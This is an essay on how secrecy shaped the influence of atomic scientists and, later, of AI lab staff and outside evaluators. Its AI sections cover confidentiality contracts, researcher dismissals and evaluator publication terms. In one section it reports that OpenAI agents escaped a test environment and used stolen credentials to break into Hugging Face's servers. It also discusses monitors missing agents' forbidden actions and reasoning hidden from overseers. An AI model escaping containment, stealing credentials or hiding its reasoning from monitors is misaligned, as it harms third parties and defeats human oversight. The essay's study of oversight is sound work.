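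Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. According to the museum, it passed from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret. Ord says instead that it went through Byrnes, who opposed it. The museum's version seems more convincing because it names each person who handled the document. In both accounts, Truman never saw it.

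Delay and secrecy kept the petitioners from being heard, but a hearing probably would not have changed the decision. Ralph Bard, the navy's under-secretary and a member of the Interim Committee, urged in late June that the United States warn Japan a few days before using the bomb. Even though he was an official and not a troublesome scientist, his advice changed nothing. The Allies' July declaration to Japan demanded unconditional surrender and did not mention a new kind of weapon.

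The scientists also faced reprisals for trying to have a say. Groves searched for evidence against Szilard and even asked Churchill's science adviser whether Szilard had revealed secrets to the British. Ord says that Groves dismissed many of the signatories. According to the museum, few of them continued in weapons work after the war, since some could not get security clearance and others objected to the work.

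### Civilian control without openness

After Hiroshima, the scientists could say publicly that the bomb existed. The government also published a report, commissioned by Groves, that outlined how the project had made its uranium and plutonium.

The government next had to decide who would run nuclear research in peacetime. The War Department drafted the May-Johnson bill, which many younger scientists feared would extend military secrecy even to academic research. Groups from the project's laboratories sent representatives to Washington, where within a month they had opened a volunteer-staffed office and founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. Congressmen and journalists were eager to meet them. By the end of 1945, controversy had stalled the May-Johnson bill, and there was an alternative bill to put nuclear energy under a civilian commission. Congress passed the alternative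 as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

The defeat of the War Department's bill was the atomic scientists' clearest success, and it fits badly with a theory that influence depends mainly on access. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, who had the most prestige and the best connections, had signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly. Less famous colleagues defeated it by organising and talking to the public.

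Hansen regards the campaign as a model of responsible science. It also came at an unusually good moment, because the war was over, a legislature was deciding instead of a president and a few advisers, and people wanted to hear from the scientists who had built the bomb. The end of secrecy made the campaign possible, but its effect can't be separated from that of the other changes, which happened at the same time.

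The new law kept nuclear science subject to secrecy by creating a category called restricted data, which covered all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, and stayed secret unless the commission decided that publishing it was safe. Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but under the Atomic Energy Act a university physicist with no government contract could create a secret by doing a calculation. In 1979 the government used these provisions to delay *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb for about six months.

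Martin, Naylor and Staley (2023) note in *Secret Science* that American officials of the late 1940s applied secrecy liberally to anything with a nuclear connection, including work on reactors and radioactive tracers. When and how such work became public again often depended on politics. The younger scientists had won civilian control, but a civilian agency now enforced much of the secrecy they had feared from the army.

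The atomic scientists' influence faded as public interest fell and they returned to research and teaching. After the first Soviet test in August 1949, officials looked for a traitor among them. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to passing the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb. The FBI then watched scientists who favoured arms-control agreements, and the Federation declined until 1970.

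### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

The Soviet test also led some officials and scientists to call for a hydrogen bomb, which could be about a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, mostly scientists and chaired by Oppenheimer, for advice. In October 1949 all eight members present advised against a crash programme to build the weapon. Six thought the United States should never build it. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil and wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge to renounce it.

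Scientists had never had a better formal position. The government had asked for their advice, and they agreed in writing on the immediate question. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead against that advice.

Secrecy limited the debate, because the committee members could not publish their reasons and outside scientists could not assess them. But Teller and Lawrence lobbied hard for the hydrogen bomb, so officials who wanted one could find eminent physicists to support them. Truman also had strong political reasons to build it, since few presidents would have wanted to explain why the Soviet Union had one and the United States did not.

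Oppenheimer lost the argument and later his security clearance. In December 1953 Nichols, the officer who had handled Szilard's petition and was now the commission's general manager, sent him a list of charges. Most concerned his past links with Communists, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. At the closed hearing in 1954, the commission's lawyer used classified documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers, who lacked clearance, could not see. A board voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission upheld the decision four to one.

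Without a clearance, Oppenheimer could neither read secret material nor advise anyone who worked with it. Other government scientists could see that a scientist could lose his access and his advisory role at once, partly because of advice that officials had asked him to give. No one can measure how many of them became more careful as a result, because there is no record of the advice they withheld.

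### Private advice and public argument

Later scientists had more say when they combined inside knowledge with public argument. In 1967 President Johnson decided to deploy defences against ballistic missiles, although his science advisers told him that the Soviet Union could easily defeat the system and would build more missiles in response. Richard Nixon was putting pressure on him and claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead.

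Two senior advisers, Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, then published an article in *Scientific American* explaining the system's technical weaknesses. Meanwhile the Defense Department had chosen to put the nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities, and residents protested. The article gave members of Congress who had begun to worry about these protests an argument they could understand, and the Senate approved money for the first two sites only by the vice president's tie-breaking vote. A 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as amended in 1974, limited each country to one site with 100 interceptors.

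Much the same technical case had failed to persuade Johnson in private. Publication let the scientists reach voters who had their own reasons to oppose the system. Garwin and Bethe shared the later success with others. Von Hippel gives much of the credit to the suburban protests, and discussions between American and Soviet scientists also helped persuade the Soviet leadership.

The campaign against nuclear tests in the atmosphere provides a similar contrast. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1961 that most of the planned large tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. The American chemist Linus Pauling had no such access, but he and his allies had collected 11,000 scientists' signatures against the tests. In 1963 the Soviet and American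 governments banned all but underground tests. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments in the meantime, so neither man can take sole credit for the treaty.

### Advisers inside the secret world

Some scientists kept both their clearances and their university posts. JASON, a group of mostly academic physicists formed around 1960, met in the summers to study secret problems for the government. Its members also published in the open literature, according to Martin and colleagues. They could therefore hear both the government's evidence and their colleagues' criticism, which few wartime scientists could do.

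JASON had limited influence. In 1966 a group of its members concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not reducing the country's ability to support the war in the South, and they proposed replacing it with a barrier of sensors and mines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, adopted the idea and had part of the barrier built, but the government continued the bombing as well.

The historian Benjamin Wilson argues that the Cold War's scientific advisers were influential partly because they were less independent than they appeared. His book *Strange Stability* is about the people who developed the theory of strategic stability, a condition in which neither side would gain by striking first because the other could retaliate with its surviving missiles. In Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says that many of them represented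 weapons contractors and other powerful institutions, under arrangements hidden from the public. He says they used the idea of stability flexibly, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons, and always argued for more weapons research.

They also rejected disarmament, arguing that nobody could verify it and that the first country to rearm would have a dangerous advantage. Wilson observes that this was very convenient for the research organisations they represented. It was, but the argument may still have been correct. A country could hide a few bombs more easily than a few thousand, and the advantage of hiding them would be greatest when no other country had any.

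Wilson's account also changes the story of Garwin and Bethe. According to *Strange Stability*, Matias's (2026) review of the book, the two men first submitted a draft that supported the missile defence system, and the magazine's editors guided them towards opposing it. They also had contracts with weapons makers at the time. This makes them less heroic as public critics, but it doesn't weaken the technical objections in the published article.

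Speculation about rare dangers can increase experts' influence. Matias credits this point to another reviewer, Commander Michael Axel, who argued that policymakers feel pressure to rely on experts' forecasts when weapons are rarely used. Nobody could test a theory of nuclear war against experience. Secrecy made such theories even harder to check, because outside critics lacked the data and could not see who was paying the advisers.

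This seems to contradict the wartime story, in which secrecy kept scientists out of decisions. The difference may be in what they recommended. Szilard wanted to stop the government from doing what it had already decided to do, while the advisers in Wilson's book mostly recommended research that their sponsors wanted to fund. If the sponsors would have funded it anyway, the advisers had prestige, money and access but changed few decisions. Publishers Weekly describes Wilson's subjects as having a financial incentive to escalate the arms race, but that does not establish that their advice made a difference.

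### Whether only the decision-maker decides

Burja and Lerangis generalise from a single project. Langosco accepts a weaker version of their claim, that anyone who wants influence needs a good understanding of the institutions involved. Langosco is sympathetic to the stronger version but not convinced.

The word "reliably" makes the stronger version hard to refute. Suppose a president would choose the safer of two policies one time in ten without an adviser, and three times in ten with her. She does not reliably affect his decisions, because he still chooses the riskier policy most of the time. But she changes the outcome one time in five, which is a lot of influence over something as important as nuclear weapons.

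Lerangis's own essay contains a good counterexample. In 1940 Bush, who had no power to create a wartime research agency himself, persuaded Roosevelt in less than ten minutes to create one that would report directly to the president. He had first won support in the military, Congress and the administration, above all from Roosevelt's close adviser Harry Hopkins, and he had colleagues ready to staff the agency. He later admitted that it had been an "end run" around the established channels, although he did not tolerate such manoeuvres from the scientists under him. Szilard had no strong organisation behind him, little political skill and nothing to bargain with, but a scientist can acquire backing, skill and bargaining power without becoming president.

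Holding the decision is not always enough either. If Roosevelt really did agree with Bohr, he still gave way to Churchill.

The reader who commented on Langosco's review offered another explanation: officials regarded the physicists as experts on developing the bomb and saw no reason to defer to them on its use. This is partly fair, because knowing how a bomb works does not help anyone judge whether Japan is about to surrender. But the scientists also made a technical judgement that mattered greatly for policy when they predicted that the Soviet Union would soon build its own bomb. American leaders did not believe this, and the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima.

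Political interests may have mattered more than either secrecy or expertise. Langosco cites a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that concluded that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have brought about international control of nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946. The American and Soviet governments did not trust each other enough, so the physicists might have failed even if they had published every memo they wrote.

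Secrecy best explains the scientists' failures when they lacked information or could not reach one another. Because of it, Szilard did not know government policy, the scientific panel did not know conditions in Japan, and most of the people who might have signed the petition never saw it. Secrecy explains much less about Bohr's proposal or the hydrogen bomb, because in both cases the decision-makers heard the scientists' advice and chose not to follow it.

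Ord concludes that the atomic scientists had considerable foresight and some notable successes, but did not obviously make things better overall. Their greatest influence came early, when they urged governments to build a bomb before Germany did. Einstein, who signed Szilard's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

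## What laboratory staff and outside evaluators may know and publish

AI companies keep their work secret mostly through contracts, whereas the US government kept the atomic scientists' work secret by law and military order. The companies' employees sign confidentiality agreements, which protect information, and sometimes non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the employer even when it reveals no secret. Outside evaluators, who test a company's models or inspect its safety practices, sign agreements about what they may see and publish.

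These terms weaken a researcher's influence. The people she wants to persuade cannot check a claim whose evidence is confidential, and she may lose her job or her shares, or be sued, for making it. But under the same contracts she can see evidence that no outsider has, and that evidence sometimes reaches the people who make decisions.

### Warnings that nobody can check

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's new model is dangerous, and an employee warns her that it is. She believes employees speak up in 80% of cases where the danger is real and in 20% of cases where it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the warning should raise her estimate to about 31%. Suppose she could also inspect the test results, and that doing so would expose nine out of ten false alarms. If the warning held up, her estimate should rise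 to about 82%. She might write the company a letter at 31%, but would probably hold a hearing at 82%.

Fear of reprisal changes what a legislator can learn from employees' silence. If employees speak freely and she hears no warnings, her estimate of the chance of a problem should fall from 10% to about 3%. If fear silences three quarters of those who would have warned her, it should fall only to about 9%. If she doesn't know that employees are afraid, she will still lower it to 3%. Fear might discourage weak warnings more than sound ones, which would make the remaining warnings more credible. But an employee's fear probably depends at least as much on a mortgage or a visa as on the quality of the evidence.

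Laboratory staff can often add the most on subjects that companies publish little about. Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that companies run them without some safeguards. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the tests companies publish may therefore not represent how they actually use the models. An employee could confirm or refute this by describing an ordinary week at work, but a confidentiality agreement would probably forbid it.

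### What trusted access can achieve

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has had some of the closest access of any outsider. In 2025 it reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and explained why it had rejected the others (METR, 2025). METR believes that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent recommendations. For example, METR asked for more checks on a biology test called ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overestimated what models could do, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

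METR's influence was real but narrow. OpenAI ran different experiments because of what METR said, but METR had no say in the decision to release gpt-oss. Better experiments might have changed that decision if they had given alarming results.

Evaluators can also inform people outside the company. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. Their report appeared in late August and, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, laid the groundwork for a national panic over AI safety. Within weeks, an Anthropic researcher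 had publicly resigned and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed a slower pace of development. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident on 30 September, as listed in METR's *Updates*.

OpenAI published its own account of the incident in August, so METR and Redwood were not solely responsible for the reaction. But senators could now question someone outside OpenAI whose staff had read the records.

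### Contracts that outlast the job

OpenAI's agreements once required employees to remain silent and allowed the company to revoke stock options it had already granted. An employee with valuable options therefore had a strong financial reason not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI removed these clauses in May 2024 so that staff could "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

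Google DeepMind's contracts in Britain drew similar attention two years later. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had also just left over military work, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He objected that it made no exception for whistleblowing. Kirsch had made a formal complaint about it in September, without result, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

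Other staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same words. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. One told The Washington Post that the public often learned about possible harms from AI only because employees spoke out, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

Google partly relented. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and on 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had removed the lifelong part from contracts for new hires. New hires still may not disparage Google while they work there, and existing contracts have not changed. The executive's assurance has some value, but a later executive could decide otherwise, so staff want Google to amend the contracts themselves.

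British law already limits such clauses. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in a worker's agreement with an employer insofar as it bars the worker from making a "protected disclosure". A disclosure is protected only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show a specified kind of failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety.

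This would probably protect an engineer who revealed that her employer had hidden a dangerous fault. Whether it would protect one who said the company was building AI too fast is less clear, because a court would have to decide whether she had disclosed information that tends to show a danger or had only given an opinion about one. Work for a foreign military can be lawful and still seem wrong to the people who do it, so a critic like Liguori may have no specified failure to report. The clause covers all this criticism, even when it relies only on public information.

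One DeepMind employee doubted that the ban was enforceable but thought it would intimidate people anyway. That seems right, because someone deciding whether to speak has to consider the cost of being sued by Google as well as the chance of losing.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed researchers over how they handled information both before and after it dropped its old exit terms in May 2024. In April 2024, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three more of its researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

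Balesni, Korbak and Wang all worked on safety and had argued for keeping AI models' reasoning visible. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025 Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged companies to preserve this record because it lets people see how AI agents make decisions. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

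The record would be much less useful if companies adopted new architectures in which a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such architectures. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel whose members included the company's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before showing it to him.

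Korbak was meanwhile OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the records, and Korbak wrote to him through OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

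On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three, in separate meetings at the same time.

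OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, which gives no details because, OpenAI wrote, it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI also spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

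The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that a manager verbally gave him one reason, the way he had communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni wrote that he had heard he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Both posts appear in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026).

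By contrast, Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, that it had not done so, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the complaint against Wang was.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this dispute, because the evidence is confidential. The company had good reason to investigate a leak about its designs, and disappearing messages would make most investigators suspicious. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and he may be right, but their deletion may also have removed the best proof of his innocence. OpenAI, for its part, has not publicly identified any document or fact that any of the three passed on.

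The effect on their former colleagues is the same whoever is right. Staff know that three people who pressed for more openness lost their jobs after talking to auditors, but not which conversation the company considered a violation. Korbak says that colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will not tell auditors "what's really going on". Both have a grievance, but such fear would be a reasonable response to a rule that nobody has explained. Korbak wants companies to write down how staff may communicate with auditors. Clear written rules would also help OpenAI, because an employee who broke one could hardly claim to have been punished for his opinions.

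### What the companies promised evaluators

The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR, although the company had recently promised the opposite. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a laboratory with nearly the same access as its staff. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman made a matching commitment, and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that calls for independent evaluation but does not describe how it should work.

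In private, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having employees watch the embedded evaluators at work and barring those evaluators from working at another laboratory at the same time. One source said Anthropic's position had begun to soften by 8 October.

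The companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But a contract that Reuters saw lets a company keep any confidential information out of an evaluator's report. This can amount to editorial control when the evaluator has learned almost everything in the report under a duty of confidence.

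More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter in which evaluators ask for, at minimum, independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argue that an embedded evaluator should not have other significant business with the company it assesses, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains. Anthropic's first choice, Faculty, fails that condition because it belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Anthropic will also pay for the work. Faculty's staff may still be scrupulous, but a critical report could put a much larger business relationship at risk.

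Evaluators without commercial ties depend on the companies too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes their relationship with the companies as lopsided, with no common rules to protect evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access and know "that it comes at a cost".

The companies have some reason to worry about leaks, because each evaluator that receives a laboratory's designs is another organisation from which they could leak. METR (2026) reports that only researchers working on an evaluation can see what an unreleased model writes, and that staff refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Attackers still stole a METR key for using public models in 2026 and later probed its systems,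 though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### What evaluators have been able to publish

The Hugging Face investigation took place before any of these negotiations had finished. OpenAI and the evaluators planned two days of work, but it grew to six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after the evaluators had noticed gaps.

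OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by the findings. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

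This concern is understandable and may even lead to more disclosure over several years, but readers cannot tell how much it changed the report.

In a separate pilot between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from each nonprofit tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

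Anthropic then offered METR better terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that from October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

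Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. A probationary period makes some sense for an unfamiliar organisation, but it gives newcomers a reason to please Anthropic while the company decides whether to promote them.

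METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures. Anthropic says that architectures have a high risk of leaking. Balesni and Korbak were worried about architectures because they can determine how much reasoning a model does out of sight. METR could look for signs of such reasoning, for example by testing how well a model solves hard problems without writing anything down, but it could not inspect the design of the next model and warn the public before Anthropic trained it.

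OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. So the dismissed researchers' fear that OpenAI would pull back from METR did not come true. METR's deals with both companies suggest that any ban on working at two laboratories at once does not cover whole organisations, though it may still cover individuals.

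These pilots are short and limited in scope. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It may not make public its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement is less than METR had proposed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement was nothing like the employee-level access Altman had pledged. The evaluators cannot use the company's internal messaging system, may talk only to certain people, and will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. All three of the dismissed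 researchers made similar objections.

Apollo has published its terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

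The rule on conversations protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' misunderstandings of a project. But an employee's account is most valuable when the documents don't record what happened. Under these terms, an engineer who tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning depends on Apollo finding other evidence or OpenAI confirming her account, and after the October dismissals she may decide not to mention the incident.

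### What each contract term lets the public learn

The agreements differ most in how they treat findings the company dislikes. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a company's monitoring system misses one in five of an agent's forbidden actions because the model's new architecture lets the agent plan them without writing anything down. The company considers the architecture a trade secret. The table compares what would become public under different terms.

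| Contract term | What the public could read | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The company approves the text | Possibly nothing | The whole finding |
| The company redacts, and the evaluator may not mention it | The monitor misses one action in five | The cause, and the fact that the company removed it |
| The company redacts, and the evaluator may disclose it | The monitor misses one action in five, and the company removed the cause | The cause |
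| The company must object by a deadline | The same as under the term it accompanies, but by a known date | Whatever the company removes in time |
| An independent arbiter rules on objections | The cause as well, if the arbiter rejects the company's objection | The cause, if the arbiter upholds it |

Requiring the company's approval to publish is the worst contract term for the public, even if the company never uses it to suppress anything. Readers cannot tell whether an evaluator found no problems or found some that the company would not let it publish, so they have little reason to trust a favourable report. This also hurts honest companies that get good results.

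Disclosing that redactions were made reveals very little of what a company wants to keep secret, and it gives readers much more reason to trust what remains. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, its staff member Lucas Sato listed the kinds of material METR had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. Once an evaluator usually makes such statements, a missing one may suggest that something important was removed, but it could also mean that the evaluator had no right to make the statement, as happened to METR in the monitoring pilot, regardless of what OpenAI had removed.

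Readers still have to trust the evaluator. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025, it saw an unredacted draft of the company's internal review and asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions it expected to be crucial. METR (2025) noted that it could not publish the answers. Outside readers therefore knew that METR was satisfied with the answers, but could not assess them for themselves.

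The same difficulty was more serious in November 2026, when METR concluded from Anthropic's internal data that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his two reasons, that the details were commercially sensitive and that they might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason, which is the acceleration argument for secrecy, is plausible here, but it supports the same redactions that a company with purely commercial motives would make. McCandlish deserves credit for disclosing the redactions and admitting that they made the work harder to check.

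An arbiter would help most in cases like this, where the trade secret is also the evidence about risk. The arbiter might order the company to publish a less detailed description, or at least confirm that the redacted evidence supports the conclusion. This would require technical knowledge, access to the redacted material and no financial ties to the company. A government institute such as Britain's AISI might qualify, although a government can have its own reasons for keeping a capability secret. Neither the terms Reuters reported for Anthropic nor those Apollo published mention an arbiter. Under both, the company makes the final decision on the redacted passage, and the evaluator has the right to complain.

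Deadlines matter because a report can lose its value while the parties argue. The monitoring pilot ended on 11 August, and the public summary appeared ten weeks later, on 22 October. Some of that time may have gone into repairs, which would justify a delay. METR asked in October for a right to timely publication. A firm deadline, perhaps with an extension for flaws the company is fixing, would prevent the company from delaying an unwelcome report until after it had released the model. It would also put pressure on evaluators, who might have to publish before they understood their findings.

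Redaction rules do not cover the changes in emphasis and tone that METR and Redwood made to the Hugging Face report. Evaluators could publish the company's comments next to their final text to show readers what it had asked for. A more direct remedy would be to make evaluators' access depend less on the company's goodwill, because evaluators who know they will be invited back need not worry about losing access over a report.

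Publication rights also don't help an evaluator publish evidence it never sees. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's November announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". METR and Redwood's August report covered one of the 80.

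## Resignation, refusal and the threat to publish as sources of influence

Researchers who are not allowed to tell outsiders what they know can still refuse to work. An employer that needs their skills may give way to keep them, even if their arguments persuaded no one. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of DeepMind, said that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet", because they were in short supply.

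Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, quoted this remark and asked why some of the campaigns that AI researchers had run since 2013 had succeeded. He offered two explanations. One is that AI researchers are an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and what people should do about it. Decision-makers listen because they need the knowledge. Experts of this kind do best under five conditions:

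- The issue is uncertain and people care about it.
- The experts can reach the decision-makers and understand them.
- They have respected data to argue from, and their goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
- They get involved early, or while officials still treat the question as a technical one.
- They are credible, and more united than their opponents.

Belfield's other explanation is that researchers are employees with scarce skills. On this view, bargaining power is the ability to inflict losses on the other side if there is no agreement, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Employees have more of it when the employer's product needs constant upkeep and is sold to ordinary people who might object. They also have more when replacements are hard to find, when demand for their skills exceeds supply, and when they are willing to act together. Belfield thought only the last of these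 conditions, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers in 2020. Few AI researchers belonged to a union, and non-disclosure agreements kept many from complaining publicly even after they had left.

The campaigns Belfield surveyed had mixed results. An open letter on autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves, attracted 4,500 signatures from AI and robotics researchers. Campaigners got the subject onto the agenda of a UN arms-control forum but did not obtain a ban. In April 2018, 50 researchers refused to work with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed that one of its centres was developing such weapons with an arms company. The refusal succeeded in that KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on them, though KAIST gave up nothing if it had never planned to. Employees' open letters against technology companies' contracts with American immigration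 authorities had no such clear result. Belfield chose his cases as illustrations, so they cannot show how often campaigns succeed.

### How secrecy changes the threat to leave

A researcher's papers show other employers what she can do. Suppose she earns $800,000 a year and objects to a military contract. A rival company that has read her papers would offer her $900,000, so she could resign and earn more. If her employer has kept her work secret, a rival that knows only her job title would offer $500,000, and her managers could guess that she would stay. DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on some papers would weaken its researchers' position in this way, although former colleagues at other companies could vouch for them.

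Secret knowledge can also strengthen a researcher's position. If she is one of three people who understand why the company's training runs stopped failing, her departure could delay its next model by months. She may not lawfully take the method to a rival, but her employer loses her judgement whether or not she joins one. She loses this advantage once she has trained someone to replace her.

Secrecy probably also makes researchers less united. Belfield attributes much of their shared culture to open conferences and free online papers, which let people at rival companies get to know one another's work.

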